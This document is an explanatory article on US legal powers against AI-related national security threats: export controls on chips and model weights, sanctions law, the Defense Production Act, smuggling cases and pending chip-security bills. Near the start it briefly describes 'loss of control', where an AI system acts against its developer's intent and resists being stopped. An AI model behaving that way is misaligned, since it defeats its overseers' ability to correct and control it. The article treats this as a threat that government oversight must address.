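# Government Enforcement Powers Against National Security Threats from AI

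## The threats, the steps of enforcement and the security laws that already exist

Government enforcement powers over artificial intelligence are the legal authorities that let a state demand information from an AI company, inspect its systems, issue it binding orders, or punish it for refusing. Two common grounds for these powers are consumer protection and national security. National security raises its own problems because the danger may come from a foreign army or a terrorist, the evidence may be secret, and a court may see the case only after the government has acted. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, the statutes officials can use mostly predate today's AI models. Congress wrote them to govern exports, wartime production, sanctions and radio.

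The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, and they can no longer withdraw it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and give users access to the model over the internet. These developers can still restrict or switch off the hosted model, so an order to withdraw it can work, but such an order would achieve little once a model's weights are published.

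### Three threats

One threat is misuse, where a person uses a model to carry out an attack that would otherwise have been beyond their skill. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 survey of US law by the Institute for Law & AI, gives the usual examples: terrorists or hostile states acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and devastating cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, sorts such risks by actor as well as by type of attack. The actor matters a good deal in law because much of American security law applies to foreign actors, such as a hostile intelligence service, but not to a citizen who asks a model at home for help with a pathogen.

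A hostile state may also acquire AI capability by buying chips, stealing weights or copying a stronger model. The harm is a lasting gain in that state's military and intelligence strength, without any single identifiable attack. Export control is the traditional response and the part of the law that fits AI best.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or operator and is hard to stop. It can happen without an attacker or a foreign buyer, and it could begin in the developer's data centre during testing, before any customer has used the model. In that case, a law that applies only to sales or shipments would apply too late or not at all.

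One threat can lead to another. A state that steals a model's weights acquires a capability, and can then remove the safeguards and use the model in a cyberattack.

### Five steps of enforcement

Acting against any of these dangers takes a government through five steps:

1. Learning of the danger. Officials need a report from the company, a tip, an intelligence source or the power to demand records.
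2. Testing it. Somebody with access to the model and the right skills has to establish whether the danger is real and how serious it is.
3. Ordering a remedy. The order may impose a licence requirement, shut out certain users, require a repair or take the model out of service.
4. Checking compliance. Officials must be able to find out whether the company did what they ordered, and whether it is still doing it.
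5. Punishing refusal. The penalty has to cost the company more than it gains by refusing.

A weakness at one step of enforcement makes the others less effective. A large fine deters little if nobody can inspect for violations, and a right to inspect achieves little unless staff can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### How US export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical information can go to foreign countries or persons. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes three parallel American regimes. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs economic sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses as well as military or similar ones. Commercial AI falls mostly under Commerce. The department's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of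 2018 (ECRA), and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and many foreign products that contain American parts or are made using American technology. A foreign product generally falls under the EAR when controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations. For some chipmaking equipment, any amount can be enough.

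Whether an item subject to the EAR needs an export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items, each with a classification number. An item outside the list usually needs a licence only if the recipient, use or destination is restricted. Published software is generally not subject to the EAR, which is the main reason the rules largely do not cover open-weight models.

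Under the EAR, "export" means either sending an item out of the United States by shipment or transmission, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind, called a "deemed export", counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which most software runs. Technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. If a company shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its California office, and the engineer is not a permanent resident, it has exported the code to China under the EAR.

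Some export controls apply to specific recipients. The Entity List names organisations and people that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, adds names by majority vote (BIS, 2025). Exporters then need a licence for the items specified in the entry, in addition to any licence the control list already requires.

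Other export controls depend on how an item will be used. An exporter who knows or has reason to suspect that an item will go into a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon needs a licence, even if the item could otherwise be exported without one. A related rule on conduct requires American people and companies to get a licence before they "support" such weapons programmes or the military intelligence services of certain countries. The Institute for Law & AI calls the definition of "support" extremely broad because it includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may help them.

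BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular transaction by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without a published rule. BIS sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia on 26 August 2022, requiring a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia because of the risk of military use. ECRA has a separate provision for emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the text on FindLaw expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required". The process for identifying those technologies is slower, involves several agencies and includes a public comment period.

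BIS can investigate violations and punish them. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* and the section after it authorise subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce through contempt, as well as searches, seizures, arrests, inspections before a licence is granted and verification after goods arrive. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Congress capped civil penalties, which do not require wilfulness, at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*.

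The doubling rule makes fines large for hardware and small for cheap services. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that in 2026 BIS imposed the maximum fine of $252,500,300 over semiconductor products that went to China through South Korea, which implies sales of about $126 million. Access to a hosted model, by contrast, may cost a customer a few dollars. Doubling raises the ceiling only for contracts worth more than $187,237. Below that, the fixed sum applies, although each violation counts separately and many small ones could add up. Enforcement has still become much more active. BIS put its civil and criminal penalties for 2025 at about $324 million, against about $16 million the year before. The 2025 total includes $95 million from Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design software and hardware to parties on the Entity List. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On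 Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* quotes a US official who still considers ECRA's fines too low to deter violations. Fines for military exports can reach $1.2 million per violation.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which for many companies is probably worse than the fine. A denial bars the company from any transaction subject to the EAR and makes it unlawful for others to take part in an export transaction with it. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial order without hearing from the company first. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

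A company has few procedural grounds for challenging an export control decision. ECRA exempts most export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Civil penalties are an exception, since BIS can impose them only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the record. A company that receives an is-informed letter has no such right. Cremean finds that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions anyway.

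ECRA therefore gives the government strong powers to demand records, give orders, check shipments and punish violations, but it is weak on testing. Its enforcement powers include inspecting and seizing controlled items, but they do not expressly include requiring a developer to submit a model for safety evaluation. Experience in verifying where chips have gone also does not equip agents to judge what a model can do.

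### Three other statutes

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct industrial supply for national defence, a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. Section 705 lets the government collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Biden administration used it to require reports from developers of large models. Other provisions let the president put government contracts ahead of private ones, allocate materials and facilities, and approve voluntary agreements between companies, which give participants a defence against antitrust suits. Companies could in theory use such an agreement to pause training. The act's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so its use after that date depends on further action by Congress.

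The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* then allows the president to investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and to demand records of them. Criminal penalties match ECRA's, and the fixed civil maximum rose to $377,700 in January 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). Because the threat must come from abroad, the act is a poor fit for an accident at an American laboratory.

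IEEPA also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. The statute's examples are publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. Nobody has settled whether model weights or a model's answers also qualify. The exemption limits some export controls too. Under ECRA's emerging-technology provision, as published by FindLaw, the Commerce Department may not use that provision to control technology that falls within IEEPA's exemptions, so an order that rests on it could meet the same objection as a sanction. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay of June 2026, is therefore only partly right to treat the exemption as a limit that the EAR lack.

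Among older laws, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the government a power to shut down AI systems. In a war or national emergency, the president may close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. A device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, which shows that Congress was thinking of navigation. Many computers and servers arguably meet this definition, but no president had used the power when the Institute for Law & AI reviewed it.

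### Which powers looked promising in 2024

The Institute for Law & AI ranked these and other authorities by how useful they might be for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and spread of models. It judged five particularly promising: the DPA, the EAR, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC made the list largely because of its record in data security. It had sued companies over careless practices and won settlements that required outside audits and, in several cases, the deletion of models built on illegally collected data.

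The survey ranked Section 606(c) lower, along with the review of foreign investments and the statutes against biological and chemical weapons. The weapons statutes let the government sue to stop someone from knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organisation to develop a biological weapon. But a developer who releases a general-purpose model rarely "knows", in the required sense, that it is giving such assistance, and the survey found no precedent for such a suit against a technology that a third party might misuse. It concluded that existing law could supply pieces of an oversight regime, but that a complete one would almost certainly need new legislation.

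The government was already using some of the five for AI by then. The DPA supported the reporting duty, and IEEPA supported a proposed rule of January 2024 that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report the training of certain powerful models. Since the survey, the government has used export controls the most. BIS restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter about two of its models. The survey had described new uses of the EAR as likely in the near future, but it was referring more to general licensing rules than to a letter to one firm. The government has also used its purchasing power, excluding an AI supplier on national security grounds.

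### One capability, three ways out of the country

Suppose an American company trains a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and a hostile state's military wants the same ability. The military could buy advanced chips and train its own model, obtain a copy of the American model's weights, or open an account, perhaps under a false name, and query the hosted model.

The EAR work well for chips because a chip is a physical thing that BIS can describe by its performance, list, license and look for after delivery. A seller who ships one without a licence has plainly exported it, and the penalty can be set at twice its price. The EAR work less well when the military rents the chips, because it can then use an American data centre without any chip leaving the country. The cloud rule of January 2024, which drew on IEEPA, was meant to close that gap.

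Export controls are harder to apply to a weights file, but they may still apply. Sending the file abroad is a transmission out of the country, and the Harvard Law Review essay considers access to weights to be probably a release of technology. It is unclear, however, whether any rule requires a licence for it. The essay reports that BIS rescinded its rule on model weights in May 2025, but the printed text of BIS's *Part 734* still contained a provision on weights in April 2026. Without an entry on the control list, officials would have to base a licence requirement on the recipient, the use or a letter. A company that stores properly encrypted, unclassified weights in a foreign data centre has not exported them, provided that it keeps them out of a group of restricted countries and gives nobody else the key. Handing over the key requires the same authorisation as handing over the file.

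If the developer publishes the weights, the EAR normally doesn't cover them, because it excludes published software. A rule against publishing weights would also raise a constitutional question, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as prior restraints on speech. The Institute for Law & AI thought the government's case might be stronger for weights than for source code, because weights instruct a machine and no human can read them.

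When the military uses the hosted model, it receives only answers. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and it is disputed whether access to a hosted model is an export. IEEPA covers services more easily, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based ones, but IEEPA requires a declared emergency and exempts informational materials. The EAR's rule on "support" may fit better than IEEPA or the EAR's rules on exports, because it governs what an American company does, whether or not anything crosses a border. However, the rule depends on the company knowing whom it is serving or on BIS telling it, and both are difficult when a customer uses a false name.

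Nothing is exported if the model stays in the United States, as when an American criminal uses it against an American hospital, or a developer's own model stops following instructions inside a data centre in Virginia. For those cases, the security statutes provide the DPA's power to demand information and the untried power to close equipment under section 606(c). Neither power gives an agency a clear right to test the model and order a repair.

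## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing power

American export controls on AI began with chips. BIS restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China on 7 October 2022 and revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and was also meant to stop sales through third countries, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Chinese companies then began renting chips in data centres abroad, and the newest rules mainly address this practice.

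### From a performance threshold to a licence

BIS measures a chip mainly by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is based on the manufacturer's performance claims. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832.

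As of early December 2026, BIS decides on chip sales to China under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January. It reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It applies a presumption of denial to faster chips. The TPP figures below come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

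| Chip | Approximate TPP | Policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell generation) | 54,000 | Presumption of denial |

An exporter that wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai must tell BIS how the chip performs and how many it has shipped to American customers. Its total shipments of that product to China and Macau may not exceed half that number, so a company that has shipped a million to American customers can send at most 500,000. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from one.

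The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. The application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample to confirm that the chips match the application. BIS and other agencies then decide on the application. If the exporter neither supplies the certifications nor commits to supplying them before export, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

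The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company could therefore get approval for H200s in Shanghai and still face a presumption of denial for the same chips at its subsidiary in Malaysia. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that sales to companies headquartered in China need a licence even when they operate elsewhere.

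Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect money on them. In December 2025, President Trump announced that H200 chips could go to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, and a separate tariff action accompanied the January rule, as JD Supra explains. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips enter the United States, incur the tariff and then leave for China.

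By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips on 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The buyers included Tencent, with 150,000, and Alibaba, with 75,000. About 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies now on a Pentagon list of firms with ties to the Chinese military. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon did not formally relist Alibaba, Baidu and BYD until June, after the approvals, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

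None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the three months to October, but in November its acting chief executive said the company had stopped selling them, even for orders the US government had already approved. In early December, the law still allowed licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia was not making any.

### Smuggling cases

A licence requirement does little to stop a buyer who gives a false destination. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes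 two of the prosecutions. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

These sums are allegations and cover only the schemes that investigators discovered, so they are a poor guide to the total. Trade figures are less direct evidence. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as BIS tightened its rules on China. National Law Review attributes the rise partly to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers and partly, probably, to smuggling. Import figures alone do not show how much each contributed. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless treats smuggling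 as large enough to undermine the controls.

### Megaspeed: what officials allege and what they have shown

The case of Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, involves both chip rental and alleged smuggling. According to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created an offshore unit. A year later Megaspeed's head, Alice Huang, committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Bloomberg's review of trade records put the company's total purchases at about $4.6 billion, and that it rented much of the equipment to Alibaba.

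Officials have given this account of their own actions. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

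Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* describes the claim that the company sent chips to China as an allegation, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Alibaba has called the listing of its unit Apex Enterprise Solutions "erroneous". BIS needs only a reasonable belief to list a company, so a listing does not prove diversion.

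Each suspicion raises a different legal question. Moving controlled chips into China without a licence would be a violation wherever Megaspeed was based. Selling advanced chips to Megaspeed would have needed a licence if its ultimate parent was Chinese, but Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Renting computing power in South-East Asia to Alibaba appeared lawful until BIS said otherwise in November 2026. An inspector who found every chip in its rack could have ruled out smuggling at that site without learning who controlled Megaspeed or whether its rental business was legal.

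The case reportedly became a political scandal over another allegation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. According to the roundup, he acknowledged an affair and resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. The roundup also reports that Beijing rejects the espionage claim and that no court has tested it.

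Congress is also asking why the listing took so long. According to the Times, Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly complained that his department wanted restrictions on Megaspeed earlier. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but have not reported finding that they did.

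### How much BIS can enforce

BIS has sufficient penalties, as the fines in the South Korean and Cadence cases showed. The joint statement claims an 18-fold rise in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. Commerce has used the Entity List much less, adding nobody between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. More investigators would not have changed that decision, since the companies had already been flagged.

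Political pressure may have affected licensing too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia, however, says that review of its H200 applications took more than half a year.

BIS also relies on others for much of the checking. Private laboratories test the chips, sellers screen the buyers, and BIS agents abroad need local cooperation of the kind Singapore gave. This saves BIS a great deal of work, but it leaves part of the checking to companies that make money from the sale.

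### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

BIS's October 2023 rule restricted chip exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not state whether a chip that stayed in Malaysia but did calculations for a company in Beijing was "for" that company. In mid-November 2026, BIS released a new rule to settle the question, effective 19 November. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this wording as a sign that the government was divided.

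An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The limit equals the computing power of 758 H200 or 334 B200 chips. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have received in a year without a licence under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has now formally rescinded.

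If a Malaysian data centre with 2,000 H200s rented 700 of them to Chinese companies, it would provide about 11.1 million TPP and stay below the limit. If it rented out 800, it would provide about 12.7 million, and any supplier who knew this would need a licence to send it advanced chips. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work as a unified whole, so an operator could not avoid the limit by splitting the 800 between two connected sites. Unconnected sites appear to count separately, which may let a Chinese customer stay below the limit by renting smaller amounts from several operators.

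The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. When the Malaysian operator goes from 700 rented chips to 800, BIS treats the change of use as an "in-country transfer", even though no chip has moved. The operator then needs permission, even if it had no part in the original import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that putting the chips into a foreign-made machine does not exempt them. Centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS has promised only case-by-case review.

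A seller must collect the data centre's customer checks, including checks on who owns each customer, to show that it did not know of a prohibited use. If the centre will not supply them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of such a use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before going ahead. Suppliers must also tell recipients that a later change to a restricted use will need permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also impose the licence requirement on individual companies by sending them an is-informed letter.

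BIS exempted systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. It also left out data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company that rents the same 800 chips in Virginia falls outside the rule.

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips directly to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties.

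Within about a week, Nvidia had paused orders from data-centre operators in the four South-East Asian countries, the Financial Times reported. One of the newspaper's sources called the pause a stopgap until the administration explained how to get licences.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Export Control Reform Act has not changed on that point. BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the statute to remote access through cloud computing. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law, and considers BIS's authority for parts of the November rule unclear. The government's best argument is probably that it regulates the hardware, which is subject to the EAR wherever it goes, and only restricts how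 the owner may use that hardware.

BIS's new reading of the October 2023 rule is harder to defend. BIS says the rule always required a licence where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about earlier data-centre projects "contestable".

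BIS put the rule into effect before taking comments, which companies can submit until 19 January 2027. A more direct challenge might come in a penalty case, where an operator facing a fine for rentals in 2024 could argue at its hearing that it had followed BIS's published advice.

### Three bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act had some support from both parties but had not become law by mid-November, and the outgoing Congress has little time left to pass it as a separate bill. Its main idea may still become law through the annual defence bill. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act prepared for that bill also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If Congress passes them, BIS will have a stronger legal basis for its controls on rented chips.

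The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Senator Jim Banks and colleagues introduced it in April, would also reduce BIS's discretion over sales to China. The January 2026 policy took effect the day BIS published it, without public comment. Under the bill, BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days for licences sent during the summer. Each submission would have to include the buyer's name, the number of chips, and certifications that the sale would not harm national security and that enforceable mechanisms ensured that the buyer did not support a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

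The Senate text would cancel existing licences for sales to countries of concern, including the approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. BIS would have to refuse new licences until 14 days after the government had sent Congress a strategy for AI competition. The bill's "restricted" class of chips starts at 21,000 TPP, the same threshold as in the January policy. The threshold drops to 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so a new chip with a third of the H200's performance would count as restricted. Nvidia could not avoid the law by redesigning its chips, as it had avoided earlier controls with the A800 and H800.

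Congressional negotiators have since revised the bill. Eastland reports that the revised version would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it includes a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a technical location check or regular audits at the buyer's site. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires "periodic" audits but not surprise visits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims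 no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could meet it by ordering unannounced inspections.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding to the defence bill the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. This was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

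### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The strictest option in the Chip Security Act is a "ping". A trusted server at a known location sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key in its hardware and returns it. The server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

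Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables bend and equipment adds delay. A radio link could weaken this bound, because radio signals can travel almost 1,500 kilometres through air in 5 milliseconds.

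If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in China. Even Hainan, China's southern island province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal through fibre would need about 20 milliseconds to travel there and back. A 10-millisecond answer to a server in Hanoi would prove much less, because Guangzhou is within 1,000 kilometres and a chip there could answer in that time. The checking server therefore has to be close to the place where the chip should be.

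A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia. A chip that does not reply may have been smuggled or simply switched off. Either result gives officials little more than a reason to inspect the site. The check also depends on how well the hardware protects the chip's secret key, because someone who extracted the key could answer from a different device near the server.

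A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in South-East Asia while Alibaba rented them, they would have passed every location check. Enforcing the November rule therefore also requires customer and ownership records.

The industry's position on the feasibility of chip tracking has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise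 in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits.

### Lost sales and China's own chips

Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls give away a large market. In April 2026 he called conceding it "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, and the revenue will help those chipmakers catch up. BIS published the January policy with a related argument from Kessler that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters of strict controls reply that computing power is what Chinese laboratories lack, and that every advanced chip sold to them reduces the American lead.

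The sales Nvidia has given up are small compared with its other business. Its $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October were about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. An open market would bring in more, since the United States approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell. The size of the applications also supports the case for controls, because it suggests that Chinese companies could not get enough comparable chips at home.

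The evidence on China's own industry is more ambiguous. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to a Reuters report in izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had said as early as January 2026 that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Relaxing the controls did not end China's effort to replace American chips, which weakens the case for selling more of them. But the offer came after three years of restrictions, which may themselves have convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. The episode therefore cannot show how hard China would have pushed to replace American chips if the restrictions had never been imposed.

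The US government is also trying to slow the replacement directly. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, and the MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Allied companies would bear part of the cost. The Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators have softened the bill so that such companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

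## Export controls on model weights, model outputs and copied models

The chip rules make it harder for a foreign rival to train a powerful model. A rival could instead copy a model an American company has already trained, by obtaining its weights or collecting its answers in bulk. BIS wrote an export control for weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and repealed it in November 2026.

### The control on closed weights

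The control was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published five days before leaving office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations.

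BIS relied on an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that BIS also thought export controls would be easier to evade with weights than with chips, because a copied file can be sent anywhere in the world immediately.

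BIS used training computation as a proxy for what a model can do, so a company could classify its model without testing it for dangerous abilities. The notes to 4E091 explain the count with a very simple network. If the network has N weights, processing one item of training data takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D items therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. A model trained on 30 trillion items falls just below the threshold if it has 500 billion weights (9 × 10²⁵ operations) and above it if it has 600 billion (1.08 × 10²⁶).

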